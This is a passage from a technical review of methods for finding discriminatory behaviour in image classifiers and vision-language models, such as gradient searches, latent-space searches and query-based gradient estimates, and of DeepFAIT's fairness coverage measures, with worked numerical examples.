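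The same-sign rule works because x′ starts nearer the boundary and crosses it first. With these gradients, x′ crosses once the step exceeds about 1.14, and x crosses once it exceeds 2.0. Any step between those values gives a discriminatory pair, but a step of 2.1 takes both images across and leaves a fair pair with label 0. ADF chooses the counterpart with the largest output difference because a wide initial gap makes a step less likely to take both images across. This is less of a problem when there are many labels, as in DeepFAIT's two tasks, because both images may leave their original age group and still make a discriminatory pair if they land in different ones.

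The same reasoning suggests that fairer classifiers will be harder to test this way, because their gaps are narrower. Quan and colleagues report that NeuronFair, which also uses gradients, took 3,324 seconds to find only 148 discriminatory instances in tabular models that another method had already repaired. A failed search is therefore weak evidence of fairness. On small networks, Huang and colleagues' solver-based methods found violations that baseline testing had missed.

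#### What happens in a linear model

The simplest case is a linear model, whose score is s(x) = w · x + b, with a fixed weight for each input. For any shared perturbation,

s(x + p) − s(x′ + p) = w · (x + p) − w · (x′ + p) = w · (x − x′).

The perturbation shifts both scores by the same amount, so it can't change the gap between them. It can still give the two images different labels by shifting the scores until only one is positive.

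If a linear loan model adds 0.3 to every man's score, most decisions stay the same because most applicants score well above or well below the threshold. A search with shared perturbations finds applicants close enough to the threshold for the 0.3 to change the decision, although the gap between men and women is no larger there. In a deep network, the perturbation can also change the gap, so a generated pair may reflect a difference that was there from the start, one that the perturbation enlarged, or some of both.

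#### Scores and probabilities

The stated goal seems more reasonable if M is a probability rather than a score. Zhang and colleagues use M for the label elsewhere, so their notation doesn't make clear which they mean. A common way to turn a score s into the probability of label 1 is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). This curve is steepest at s = 0, so a given score gap produces a larger probability gap near the boundary. Pushing both images towards the boundary can therefore increase the probability gap while reducing the score gap.

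The table applies this formula to the invented example. Its last row follows the signs of the gradient of the probability gap, which gives p = (−1.2, +1.2, +1.2).

| Perturbation | Scores | Score gap | Probabilities of label 1 | Probability gap | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 and 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.88 and 0.69 | 0.19 | Same |
| Same-sign rule | 0.80 and −0.04 | 0.84 | 0.69 and 0.49 | 0.20 | Different |
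| Widen the score gap | 3.56 and 1.52 | 2.04 | 0.97 and 0.82 | 0.15 | Same |
| Widen the probability gap | 1.16 and −0.16 | 1.32 | 0.76 and 0.46 | 0.30 | Different |

Widening the probability gap changes pixels 1 and 2 exactly as the same-sign rule does, but it also changes pixel 3. The same-sign rule leaves pixel 3 unchanged because its gradients have opposite signs, yet it is the only pixel that raises one score while lowering the other. The same-sign rule can therefore discard the pixels that best separate the two images, though an invented three-pixel example can't show which rule works better on real networks.

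#### The published rationale

In their work on ADF, Zhang and colleagues justify the same-sign rule differently. They argue that the two gradients are equal for the features it selects. The pair is then probably at a local minimum of the output difference, so moving those features may enlarge it. But two gradients with the same sign need not be equal. On pixel 1 above, they are 0.6 and 0.5. Even if they were equal, the pair could be at a local maximum, where any move would make the output difference smaller. Wang and colleagues explain the same kind of step more convincingly, as lowering the classifier's confidence in the original label for both inputs until one of them crosses the boundary.

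ADF's version for text comes closer to the stated goal. One variant finds the word for which the two gradients differ most, then replaces it with a similar word chosen to move the text towards the boundary. Another variant adapts HotFlip, an attack that changes one text at a time. This variant estimates how differently each possible swap would affect the two outputs and picks the swap with the largest difference.

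The text experiments provide the clearest evidence that guidance helps. One of them tested a network that labels comments as toxic or not, using 1,000 Wikipedia comments that mention a country. Random swaps produced 29 discriminatory comments, ADF's first variant 131, HotFlip alone (which ignores the counterpart) 308, and ADF's adaptation of HotFlip 401. Across all 16 combinations of dataset, network and attribute, taking both texts into account increased the number of discriminatory comments by an average of 18% over HotFlip alone, and by 22% for the other variant. These results support using both gradients, but they don't test the same-sign rule, because the text variants choose words by the difference between the gradients.

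### What the method loses on photographs

Two guarantees that ADF has on tables disappear when DeepFAIT applies its rule to images.

In tabular data, ADF never changes the sensitive attribute, so a man's row remains a man's row whatever else changes. In a photograph, the same-sign rule can change any pixel, including those that convey gender. The perturbation might soften a jawline in x or darken the chin in x′, which might make the two faces differ less or more in gender than they did at first. Small changes to scattered pixels probably do neither in most cases. With changes of up to 50 levels, though, a tester should have people look at the final pair as well as the original one.

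ADF also rebuilds the counterpart from the new row in every round, so the two rows always differ only in the sensitive attribute. DeepFAIT adds p to the counterpart that the attribute transformer T made at the start, so the pixel difference between the images stays x′ − x. But the definition of individual fairness compares x + p with T(x + p), which need not equal x′ + p. For example, CycleGAN might smooth away part of the perturbation or edit the altered face more strongly. A generated pair can therefore have different labels without strictly violating the definition.

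A tester can check this by running T on x + p and classifying the result, which takes one more pass through the generator. If T(x + p) also gets a different label from x + p, the pair meets the definition. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because T may have removed the perturbation from its output, leaving it only in x + p.

Clipping pixel values to the image format's maximum of 255 can make the perturbation slightly different in the two images. If a pixel value is 253 in x and 240 in x′, adding 5 to both gives 258 and 245, but clipping reduces the change in x to 2. This can't happen in ADF, which clips the row before it makes the counterpart.

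### Output gradients and momentum

EIDIG, which Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Efficient white-box fairness testing through gradient search*, developed for tables, keeps ADF's two phases and makes three changes. The first is to use the gradient of the output probability for label y, written F_y, instead of the gradient of the loss. This saves some computation, but by itself it doesn't alter the direction of a step. For the usual classification loss, J = −log F_y, and therefore

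∇J = −∇F_y / F_y.

Since F_y is positive, every component of the loss gradient has the opposite sign to the same component of the output gradient. The two images' gradients therefore agree in sign on the same features whether they are taken of the loss or the output, and EIDIG moves against the output gradient where ADF moves along the loss gradient.

EIDIG also adds momentum to the search. In each round, it halves the gradient accumulated from earlier rounds and adds the new one. It does this separately for x and x′, then compares the signs of the two totals. If a feature's gradient was 0.4 in the first round and is −0.1 in the second, the total is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the feature keeps its earlier direction even though its gradient changed sign. This can carry the search past small bumps in the classifier's output.

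In the local phase, EIDIG reuses gradient information for several trials because the small changes made in this phase barely affect it. Wang and colleagues reused it for five trials in their experiments.

On average, EIDIG found 19.11% more discriminatory instances than the earlier state of the art and was 121.49% faster. The speed advantage is better supported. When Wang and colleagues compared the methods on 14 tabular benchmarks, EIDIG was much faster than ADF, but the two did not differ significantly in how many instances they found.

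### NeuronFair's search through hidden neurons

These methods can fail when the classifier is very confident. If the probability of the current label is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the loss gradient becomes zero. The sign function then returns zero for every pixel, so the search can't move. Zheng and colleagues designed NeuronFair partly to avoid such vanishing gradients, by starting the gradient calculation at a hidden layer instead of the output.

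NeuronFair first identifies the neurons that respond most differently to the two members of a pair. For each neuron k, it averages |f_k(x) − f_k(x′)| over many pairs (x, x′), where f_k is the neuron's activation. It then scales these averages to lie below 1 and plots, for each layer, the share of neurons whose average exceeds each threshold. The layer with the largest area under this curve counts as the most biased. The "biased neurons" are those in that layer whose average exceeds the threshold at which the curve crosses y = x.

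The search then tries to increase a loss on these neurons, which for one pair is

J(x) = −Σ_k f_k(x′) · log f_k(x).

The sum also includes a random 5% of the layer's neurons, which changes to vary the search. For activations between 0 and 1, the loss is large when neurons are active for x′ but nearly inactive for x. NeuronFair computes a gradient for each image, applies momentum, and adds the two gradients. Where they point in opposite directions at a pixel, the larger one determines which way the pixel changes, whereas ADF and EIDIG would leave the pixel unchanged.

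Zheng and colleagues want the biased neurons to respond more differently to the two images, but adding the gradients doesn't directly increase that difference. Increasing the loss for x lowers f_k(x), with f_k(x′) treated as fixed, and increasing the loss for x′ lowers f_k(x′) in the same way. The sum therefore favours changes that reduce the activations for both images. As with the same-sign rule, the pair can become discriminatory because one image crosses the boundary before the other.

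For images, Zheng and colleagues tested face detectors, using pairs in which a faint pattern flips a network's estimate of gender or race. They made three changes to the search:

- They used every face as a starting point instead of drawing seeds from clusters.
- They removed the sign function, so that each pixel moves in proportion to its gradient.
- They left out the local phase, because its results would differ from one another by only a few pixels and would do little to improve the detector in retraining.

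The comparison of NeuronFair with ADF and EIDIG used 60,000 faces from CelebA and 10,000 from LFW. A pair is discriminatory here if the detector finds a face in only one of the two images. The success rate is the share of distinct generated images that were discriminatory.

| Faces and attribute | ADF | EIDIG | NeuronFair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, gender | 1,087 (11.58%) | 2,895 (12.50%) | 10,578 (69.90%) |
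| CelebA, race | 11,908 (33.54%) | 25,180 (59.87%) | 51,529 (90.15%) |
| LFW, gender | 1,204 (33.20%) | 1,105 (40.10%) | 3,950 (61.40%) |
| LFW, race | 2,269 (31.70%) | 5,304 (62.40%) | 5,457 (64.17%) |

NeuronFair found the most pairs in every setting, and overall it found 4.34 times as many as ADF and 2.07 times as many as EIDIG. Its lead is largest for gender on CelebA, but for race on LFW, EIDIG comes within 3% of its total.

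Each success rate is a share of the distinct images a method generated, and that number differs between methods. For gender on CelebA, the figures imply that ADF generated about 9,400 distinct images, EIDIG 23,200 and NeuronFair 15,100. If all 60,000 faces served as starting points, NeuronFair's 10,578 discriminatory pairs correspond to fewer than one face in five, despite its success rate of almost 70%.

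All three methods found more pairs for race than for gender. Zheng and colleagues suggest that race depends mainly on skin colour, which is easier to manipulate than the hair, make-up and face shape that indicate gender. This explanation doesn't fit their pairs very well, since the faint patterns need not visibly change the skin. The patterns for race may instead disturb the detector more.

It is also unclear how much of NeuronFair's lead comes from the biased neurons. Zheng and colleagues set the step to 0.15 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and they describe removing the sign function only from NeuronFair. If ADF and EIDIG kept the sign function and used the same step, each round would have moved every selected pixel value by about 38 levels out of 255. Steps that large could easily carry both images across the boundary together. Zheng and colleagues report that ADF and EIDIG made much larger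 overall changes than NeuronFair. Rerunning ADF and EIDIG with smaller steps would show whether NeuronFair chooses better directions or mainly benefits from making smaller changes.

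## Searching through a generative model or without gradients

A search that changes pixels directly can produce unrealistic images, such as two faces covered in the same coloured grain. If the classifier treats those faces differently, a developer may reasonably doubt that it would do so with ordinary photographs. A tester can avoid this problem by searching over latent codes z, from which a generator G builds images. Every candidate is then an image that G can produce, and if G is well trained, most of these look like photographs.

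Gradients still work here. The classifier receives x = G(z), so by the chain rule the effect of one latent number z_j on the loss is

∂J/∂z_j = Σ_i (∂J/∂x_i) · (∂x_i/∂z_j).

The first factor is the input gradient at pixel i, and the second is how much that pixel changes when z_j changes. Backpropagation computes the whole sum by continuing from the image back through the generator.

Suppose a generator has two latent numbers and produces three pixels. Raising z₁ by one unit raises pixels 1 and 2 by one unit each, and raising z₂ by one unit lowers pixel 2 and raises pixel 3 by one unit each. If the pixel gradients are (0.6, −0.4, 0.3), the latent gradients are 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for z₁ and 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 for z₂. A pixel search would raise pixels 1 and 3 and lower pixel 2, all by the same amount. The generator can't do that, because the change in pixel 2 always equals the change in pixel 1 minus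 the change in pixel 3. A real generator imposes many such restrictions, which keep the faces it generates looking like faces.

### Letting the gradient choose the edit

Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, applied the chain rule to attribute edits. They mainly used Fader Networks, the kind of editor behind *Gender Slopes*. Joo and Kärkkäinen had set the attribute numbers to a series of fixed values, whereas Joshi and colleagues let the classifier's gradient choose them. In each round, they built the edited face, measured how far the score for the original label exceeded the best other score, and adjusted the attribute numbers to reduce that lead. The search stopped when the label changed. (Their printed formula subtracts the scores in the opposite order, which would make the loss zero before the search began.)

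The target was a gender classifier with 99.7% accuracy on CelebA. The table shows its accuracy on 500 faces after the search, and after a simpler attack that tried ten random edits of each face and kept the most damaging one. The last two rows give results for AttGAN, another face editor.

| Attributes open to change | After gradient search | After ten random edits |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 52% | 89% |
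| Age | 35% | 96% |
| Nose shape | 14% | 90% |
| Age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1% | 81% |
| Five attributes (AttGAN) | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| Six attributes (AttGAN) | 39.4% | 40.4% |

Joshi and colleagues were studying attacks, but the age row can also be read as a fairness test with age as the sensitive attribute. The search found an age edit that changed the gender label for roughly 65% of faces, and each of these is a discriminatory pair if the edit changed only apparent age. That condition may well not hold, since a nose or an ageing jaw also carries information about gender, and Joshi and colleagues name the difficulty of separating attributes as a key obstacle. Traces of processing are unlikely to have caused most of the changes, because the classifier still labelled most randomly edited Fader Network faces correctly. With five AttGAN attributes, random edits did much better than the gradient,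 so gradient guidance doesn't always help.

*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) uses latent gradients without requiring a sensitive attribute to be named first. Its tool, Detect, generates an image with StyleGAN, whose "style channels" are numbers that each tend to control one visible feature. Detect computes the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to each channel, keeps the channels with the largest effects and changes them one at a time. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, then classifies the changed feature as relevant or irrelevant to the task. If changing only skin colour shifted a glasses detector's score by more than a set threshold, Detect would report a fault even if the label stayed the same.

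This could reveal a dependence that nobody thought to test for, but the channels don't separate features perfectly. They score 0.75 on a disentanglement measure, compared with 0.54 for StyleGAN's intermediate latent code. Chen and colleagues decided against diffusion models, which make high-quality images but need more computation and separate features less well. A gradient search through a diffusion model would also have to apply the chain rule through many denoising steps.

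### Latent Imitator

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Imitator*, search latent space without any gradients from the classifier. They approximate its decision boundary with a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat surface in a space of many dimensions, and then use simple geometry. For a classifier with two labels, the method works as follows:

1. Draw a million random codes, generate an example from each, and record the classifier's label and confidence.
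2. Discard codes with a confidence below 0.7 and resample the rest to get 50,000 for each label. Fit a linear support vector machine, which finds a hyperplane w · z + b = 0 between the two groups. Scale w to length 1, so that w · z + b is the signed distance from z to the hyperplane.
3. Move each code onto the hyperplane in one step: z₀ = z − (w · z + b)w.
4. Add a candidate on either side, z₀ + λw and z₀ − λw, with λ = 0.3 by default, because the real boundary is curved and may lie a little way off.
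5. Fit a second hyperplane, w_p · z + b_p = 0, between codes for male and female faces. Reflect each candidate across it: z′ = z − 2(w_p · z + b_p)w_p.
6. Generate both images and compare their labels.

Subtracting the distance once in step 5 would put the code on the gender hyperplane, so subtracting it twice puts it equally far away on the other side. The edit is therefore large for a face with strongly masculine features and very small for an androgynous one.

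In two dimensions, let w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −1, and let the gender hyperplane be the vertical axis, with w_p = (1, 0) and b_p = 0. The code z = (2, 1) is at a signed distance of 1.2 + 0.8 − 1 = 1 from the classifier's approximate boundary, so step 3 moves it to z₀ = (1.4, 0.2). The reflection of z₀ is (−1.4, 0.2), at a signed distance of −0.84 + 0.16 − 1 = −1.68. Since z₀ is on the approximate boundary and its reflection is well on the negative side, a small step from z₀ to the positive side should give a discriminatory pair.

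More generally, if d is a code's distance from the classifier's hyperplane and d_p its distance from the gender hyperplane, reflection changes d to

d′ = d − 2d_p(w · w_p).

If w and w_p are perpendicular, w · w_p = 0 and the reflection leaves d unchanged. The more the two directions overlap, the more changing the gender moves the face towards one label. But the overlap may come from the generator. If women smile more often than men in its training photographs, its gender direction may also add a smile.

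Latent Imitator avoids one of DeepFAIT's problems because it makes the counterpart after the search has moved the code. The final pair therefore fits the definition of individual fairness, with the reflection as the attribute transformer. Both images should also carry the generator's traces, as in Denton and colleagues' pairs.

#### The test on a smile classifier

Xiao and colleagues tried the method on a ResNet-50 that they had trained on CelebA to detect smiles. They generated the faces with Progressive GAN, a ready-made face generator. In one hour, they ran about 50,000 test cases and found about 5,000 discriminatory samples for gender. In their published examples, the classifier labelled the men as not smiling and the women as smiling. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the classifier favours "smiling" for women's faces, but they report no human check of whether the women's smiles were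 the same as the men's. Such a check would be useful because, in Shukla's StyleGAN2 example, making a face more feminine also exaggerated the smile.

The method deliberately searches near the boundary, so its 10% success rate doesn't estimate how often the classifier discriminates. The rate is rather low even for such a search, given that the smile classifier Jung and colleagues tested changed its label on 18.06% of their human-checked pairs, which came from ordinary photographs. The comparison is loose because the classifiers and faces differ, but the low rate may mean that the hyperplane matched the real boundary poorly.

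The evidence that the hyperplane helps comes from tabular data. On Census Income, Latent Imitator found an average of 56,637 discriminatory rows with the fitted hyperplane and 8,418 with a random one. The rows it generated for neural networks also resembled the real data more closely, scoring 80% to 83% on a measure of naturalness, compared with 63% to 74% for ADF, EIDIG and NeuronFair.

Extending the method to many labels would take more work. A classifier with nine age groups has 36 pairs of labels, each with its own boundary, though a tester could begin with the eight pairs of neighbouring groups. The 2,622 celebrities in DeepFAIT's other task form about 3.4 million pairs. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024) targets one boundary at a time by searching StyleGAN's latent space for images for which the classifier gives two chosen labels nearly equal probabilities. It isn't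 a fairness method, so the tester would still have to make each image's counterpart.

### What the generator leaves out

A latent search can find discrimination only among the images that the generator G produces. If G's training photographs include few elderly Black women, it may generate them poorly or rarely, and the search will miss a classifier's failures on them. The classifier may have learned from the same photographs, as the smile classifier did from CelebA, so G is likely to be weakest on the same groups as the classifier, which are the groups a tester most needs to examine.

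Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a well-trained GAN, and note that testers can download one for images. Downloading saves training time, but it means relying on someone else's choice of training photographs. As a simple precaution, testers could generate a few thousand random faces and count how many belong to each group before trusting a search that finds nothing.

Some testers deliberately narrow the range further with truncation, which keeps latent codes close to the average and usually gives cleaner but less varied images. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) compared two truncation methods for testing classifiers of digits, clothing and small pictures of objects. Mixing latent codes, with a binary search to set the mixture, exposed more faults than random truncation and gave more valid and more varied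 images. Validity and variety therefore don't always conflict, although none of these datasets contains faces and the study didn't test fairness.

### Estimating gradients from queries

Many testers can't read the classifier's weights at all, because a company offers it only as an online service. MAFT, the method by Wang and colleagues mentioned earlier, keeps the two-phase search of EIDIG but estimates its gradients from the classifier's output probabilities. To estimate the gradient for feature i, it adds a small amount h to that feature alone and measures the change in the output f:

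g_i ≈ (f(x + h·e_i) − f(x)) / h,

where e_i is 1 for feature i and 0 for the rest. For f(x) = x² at x = 2, a step of h = 0.001 gives (4.004001 − 4)/0.001 = 4.001, and the true gradient is 4. For a smooth function, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to h until rounding takes over. In the experiments, steps of 10⁻⁶ or less gave poor results, while steps above 10⁻⁵ and up to 10 worked about equally well.

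MAFT's search tolerates rough gradient estimates because its global phase uses only the gradients' signs. Across 14 tabular benchmarks, MAFT found 5.58% more discriminatory rows than EIDIG and was 15.91% slower, but neither difference was statistically significant. On these benchmarks, then, a tester loses almost nothing by lacking access to the network's internals.

Images need far more evaluations of the classifier than tables do, because each input has to be probed separately. With n inputs, one gradient takes n + 1 evaluations. The widest table in the experiments had 137 features, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. One gradient therefore takes 150,529 evaluations, one round for a pair takes 301,058, and ten rounds take about three million. At 100 images a second, a single pair would take more than eight hours. At a dollar per thousand images, it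 would cost about $3,000.

Wang and colleagues describe a faster "vectored" version in which the number of forward passes doesn't grow with the number of features. It puts all the altered copies into one batch, which works well for 137 features, but the classifier still has to process the same number of copies. For the image above, the batch alone would take about 91 gigabytes at four bytes per value. Wang and colleagues tested only tabular data and left images for future work.

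Estimating gradients by probing the latent code instead of the pixels would take far fewer evaluations. With 128 latent numbers, as in the generator that Denton and colleagues trained, each gradient takes 129 evaluations, or about 2,600 for ten rounds on a pair. Detect includes such an estimator for classifiers whose gradients are unavailable, though StyleGAN has many more channels to probe. This combination looks like the most practical way to run a gradient search on an image service, but like other searches through a generator, it can only find images that the generator can produce.

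Some services return only a label. For these, Wang and colleagues suggest assigning probability 1 to the predicted label and 0 to all others, an approach they call coarse. Almost every probe would then give a gradient of exactly zero, because changing one input slightly rarely changes the label. Latent Imitator suits this case better, since it can fit its hyperplane to labels alone if the tester skips the confidence-filtering step.

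### Changing the objects in a scene

*Distribution-aware fairness test generation* (Rajan, Soremekun and colleagues, 2024) presents DistroFair, a tool for testing systems that list all the objects in a picture. The researchers used it to test image services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, without gradients or generated faces. DistroFair uses a different notion of fairness, under which the system should recognise every class of object about equally well. The disadvantaged group may therefore be a class of object, such as traffic lights, rather than people of a particular gender or race.

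DistroFair sorts street scenes and similar photographs into clusters and records how many objects of each class the object-detection service being tested finds in them, and at what angles. It then deletes, inserts or rotates objects to take an image outside the recorded range. For example, Microsoft's service detected three of the 15 cars in a street scene, but only two after DistroFair added two cats.

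One of DistroFair's oracles compares the output with known labels, and the other compares the outputs before and after the edit. Both ignore the class that the tool edited. DistroFair counts a class as unfairly treated if its error rate is above the mean for all classes. If the rates for people, cars and dogs are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the mean is 0.33, so DistroFair counts the system as unfair to people.

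With the known labels, about 21% of 56,544 generated images contributed to such violations, which affected 32% of the classes tested. The 32% is less striking than it sounds, because at least one class must have an above-average error rate unless all the rates are exactly equal. Almost any system therefore fails this test. Requiring a minimum gap or statistical significance would make the test more informative.

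The comparison with unedited photographs is more useful. Rajan and colleagues found 103 unfairly treated classes with the edited images and 79 with the originals, with 52 in both sets. The edited images exposed 51 classes that the originals missed, but missed 27 that the originals exposed, so it is worth testing with both. People rated the edited images about 80% as realistic as the originals overall, but rated those with inserted objects only 67% as realistic, so some of the extra errors may come from clumsy insertions.

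### Models that decline to answer

Unlike ordinary classifiers, vision-language models such as GPT and Claude may refuse to answer, which makes them harder to test. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) sampled 300 prompts from each of four bias benchmarks, which ask about things such as the occupation of the person in a photograph. Depending on the benchmark, GPT-5 refused between 49% and 97% of the prompts, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused between 81% and 100%. This left too few answers to compare groups reliably.

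Hirota and colleagues therefore attached a FairFace photograph as if it showed the user, and asked for something unrelated to the person pictured, such as a story about an imaginary character or an explanation of linear algebra. None of the 20 models they tested refused, but all of them still responded differently to different groups. For instance, stories more often featured mechanics for male users and nurses for female users.

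They scored the differences from 0 (none) to 100. For gender in stories, GPT-5 scored 14.5 and the worst open model, InternVL3.5-14B, scored 48.0. On exam questions, GPT-5 scored only 0.5 for gender, so the photograph affected its choice of characters far more than whether its answers were correct. With a limited number of stories, chance alone would keep the scores somewhat above zero, so comparing models is more informative than looking at how far each score is from zero.

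The photographs showed different people, with the mix of ages and races matched when comparing genders, so this is a test of group fairness. A tester could turn it into a pair test by attaching a photograph and its edited version, but the usual oracle would no longer work because a model can write two different stories for the same photograph. A single difference between the stories for a pair therefore doesn't prove discrimination. The tester would have to collect many stories for each image and compare their distributions, which is close to what Dwork and colleagues' original definition requires.

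## Measuring how much behaviour a fairness test suite covers

If a suite of 10,000 image pairs reveals little discrimination, the classifier may be fair, or the pairs may be so alike that they test only a small part of its behaviour. Testers of ordinary software have the same problem and deal with it by measuring coverage. The simplest kind, statement coverage, is the share of a program's statements that run at least once during testing. Testers can use it to find code that no test has run, decide when to stop testing, and direct a test generator towards the parts it has missed.

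Statement coverage is of little use for a neural network, because one photograph runs nearly all of the code. Photographs differ in the activations they produce, which are the numbers that the neurons output. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. A standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits reached 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% coverage on three networks. Coverage depends heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a six-neuron example in which one input covers four neurons (67%) at a threshold of 0 but only one (17%) at 0.75. A finer version, k-multisection coverage, divides the range of activations that each neuron showed during training into k equal sections and counts the sections that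 the tests reach.

Both versions treat each image separately, so neither measures differences within a pair. Suppose four images give a neuron the activations 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. If the pairs are (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8), changing the person's apparent gender has no effect on the neuron. If the pairs are (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2), it has a large effect in both. Neuron coverage is the same in either case, because the four activations are the same. DeepFAIT instead selects a set of neurons and measures how much their activations differ within each pair.

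### Selecting the neurons

Zhang and colleagues wanted neurons whose response to the edit is linked to a change of label. They tested each neuron as follows:

1. Run every training image x and its edited version x′ through the network, and record the difference |v(x) − v(x′)|, where v is the neuron's activation.
2. Split the N differences into two groups, n₀ from fair pairs and n₁ from discriminatory pairs.
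3. Rank all the differences together, from smallest to largest, and add up the ranks in each group to get R₀ and R₁.
4. Compute the Kruskal-Wallis statistic, H = 12/(N(N + 1)) · (R₀²/n₀ + R₁²/n₁) − 3(N + 1).
5. Call the neuron fairness-related if H is above 3.84, a value that an unrelated neuron would exceed by chance about 5% of the time.

If a neuron responds equally strongly in fair and discriminatory pairs, the two groups have similar average ranks and H is close to 0. For example, if the differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 for three fair pairs and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 for three discriminatory ones, the ranks add up to 7 and 14, so H = 12/42 · (49/3 + 196/3) − 21 = 2.33. The neuron fails the test even though its differences are clearly larger on average in the discriminatory pairs, because six pairs are too few to rule out chance.

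With a whole training set, most neurons pass. These are the results for the five deepest hidden layers of the network that names celebrities, starting with the one nearest the output:

| Layer | Neurons | Passed for race | Passed for gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC7 | 4,096 | 3,471 (85%) | 3,272 (80%) |
| FC6 | 4,096 | 2,881 (70%) | 2,672 (65%) |
| Maxpool5 | 512 | 502 (98%) | 492 (96%) |
| Conv5_3 | 512 | 504 (98%) | 490 (96%) |
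| Conv5_2 | 512 | 512 (100%) | 509 (99%) |

In the age classifier, between 83% and almost 100% of the neurons passed, depending on the layer and the attribute.

A label that fits 85% of a layer doesn't single out much. The main reason is probably the size of the sample. With two groups and no tied values, the formula for H simplifies to

H = 12 n₀n₁(P − ½)²/(N + 1),

where P is the probability that a randomly chosen discriminatory pair has a larger difference than a randomly chosen fair pair. In the six-pair example, P is 8/9. Now take an invented sample of 100,000 pairs, 20,000 of them discriminatory. A neuron passes as soon as P rises above 50.45%, which is barely different from a coin toss. It also passes if P falls below 49.55%, which means that it responds slightly less in discriminatory pairs.

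The strength of the edit may also contribute. An attribute transformer changes some faces more than others, and a bigger change tends to shift most neurons further and to make a label change more likely. Nearly every neuron could then pass, even if few of them influenced the decision. To find out whether a neuron influences the decision, a tester would have to change its activation directly and see whether the label changes.

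The size of H is more informative than the pass mark. Zhang and colleagues found that most neurons had low values and a few had very high ones. The highest values in FC7 were 9,309 for race and 646 for gender. In the invented sample above, these would correspond to P values of about 72% and 56%, so even the top neuron for gender would respond similarly in many fair and discriminatory pairs. In a larger sample, the same values of H would correspond to P values closer to 50%.

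Zhang and colleagues also compared DeepFAIT's top neurons with those chosen by two other methods, one that picks the neuron contributing most to the decision on single images and one that picks the neuron with the highest activation. DeepFAIT's neurons had a wider gap between the distributions for fair and discriminatory pairs, which is nearly guaranteed because DeepFAIT selects neurons for a gap of this kind. NeuronFair selects its "biased neurons" differently, without considering whether the label changes.

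### Five ways to compare two images

DeepFAIT compares the activations of the selected neurons in five ways. Three summarise a whole layer, and two apply to single neurons. To illustrate all five, suppose a layer has four selected neurons, with activations v = (4, 2, 1, 0) for the original image and v′ = (3, 0, 1, 2) for the edited one. A neuron is active if its activation is above 0.

- **The Tanimoto coefficient** is the number of neurons active for both images divided by the number active for at least one. Here two are active for both and four for at least one, so it is 0.5.
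- **Cosine similarity** is v · v′/(‖v‖‖v′‖), where ‖v‖ is the length of v. It compares the pattern of activations and ignores their overall strength. Here it is 13/√(21 × 14) = 0.76.
- **Spearman correlation** compares only the order of the neurons, from least to most active. It is 1 − 6Σd²/(m(m² − 1)), where m is the number of neurons and d is the difference between a neuron's two ranks. The second and fourth neurons each move by two ranks, so it is 1 − 48/60 = 0.2.
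- **Absolute distance** is |v − v′| for one neuron. For the first neuron it is 1.
- **Relative distance** is the larger activation divided by the smaller. For the first neuron it is 4/3, or 1.33.

The three layer measures are higher when the network processes the two images more similarly, whereas the distance is lower.

DeepFAIT computes the distances only if both images activate the neuron. In the example, the second neuron goes from 2 to 0 when the face changes, so neither distance includes this change. Yet a neuron that switches off when a man's face becomes a woman's may be the one a tester is looking for. The Tanimoto coefficient does reflect the change, but it gives the same result whether the neuron fell from 2 or from 200.

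A smaller problem is that the formula for Spearman correlation is exact only if no two neurons have the same activation. These networks set every negative activation to 0, so many neurons may be tied, and the results could then depend on how the software ranks ties.

### From measures to coverage

DeepFAIT divides the range of each measure into 1,000 equal bins. A bin counts as reached if at least one pair falls into it, and

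fairness coverage = bins reached/(1,000 × D),

where D is the number of places at which the tester takes the measure. For a layer measure on a single layer, D is 1. For the distances, DeepFAIT uses the ten neurons with the strongest link to fairness in each layer, so one layer has 10,000 bins.

Zhang and colleagues ran 10,000 fair gender pairs through the celebrity network and found a Tanimoto coverage of 69.5% in layer FC7. The Tanimoto coefficient ranges from 0 to 1, which is split into 1,000 bins of width 0.001, and the pairs reached 695 of them. Coverage for absolute distance was 31.04%, or about 3,104 of 10,000 bins.

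A bin may be empty because no pair of similar faces can reach it. Two nearly identical faces would have to activate almost entirely different neurons to reach the lowest Tanimoto bins. Spearman correlation runs from −1 to 1, and the same pairs reached 34.3% of its bins. If similar faces never produce a negative correlation, half the bins cannot be reached, and the pairs reached 343 of the other 500, or 69%. The percentages for different measures are therefore not comparable, and 100% is not a sensible target for any of them.

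Coverage also depends on the layer where it is measured. For the same fair pairs, Tanimoto coverage fell from 69.5% in FC7 to 57.6% in FC6, 16.4% in Conv5_3 and 0.2% (two bins) in Conv4_2. Zhang and colleagues recommend measuring in the deeper layers, which they suggest extract more information about identity. A simpler explanation for the Tanimoto results may be that nearly every neuron in the earlier layers is active for every face, which would keep the coefficient close to 1 however much the activations change. Spearman coverage in Conv4_2 was still 25.9%, so the network did process the pairs there in varied ways.

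Coverage also gives odd results at the extremes. If a classifier ignored gender altogether, both images in every pair would produce the same activations, so all the similarities would equal 1. Each layer measure would then have a coverage of 0.1%, the lowest possible. At the other extreme, an edit that garbles the face will probably produce an unusually low similarity and so reach a new bin, which counts as much as one reached by a careful edit. A tester who tries to raise coverage without checking the images may therefore fill the test suite with faces that the transformer has garbled.

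### The study of 40 altered networks

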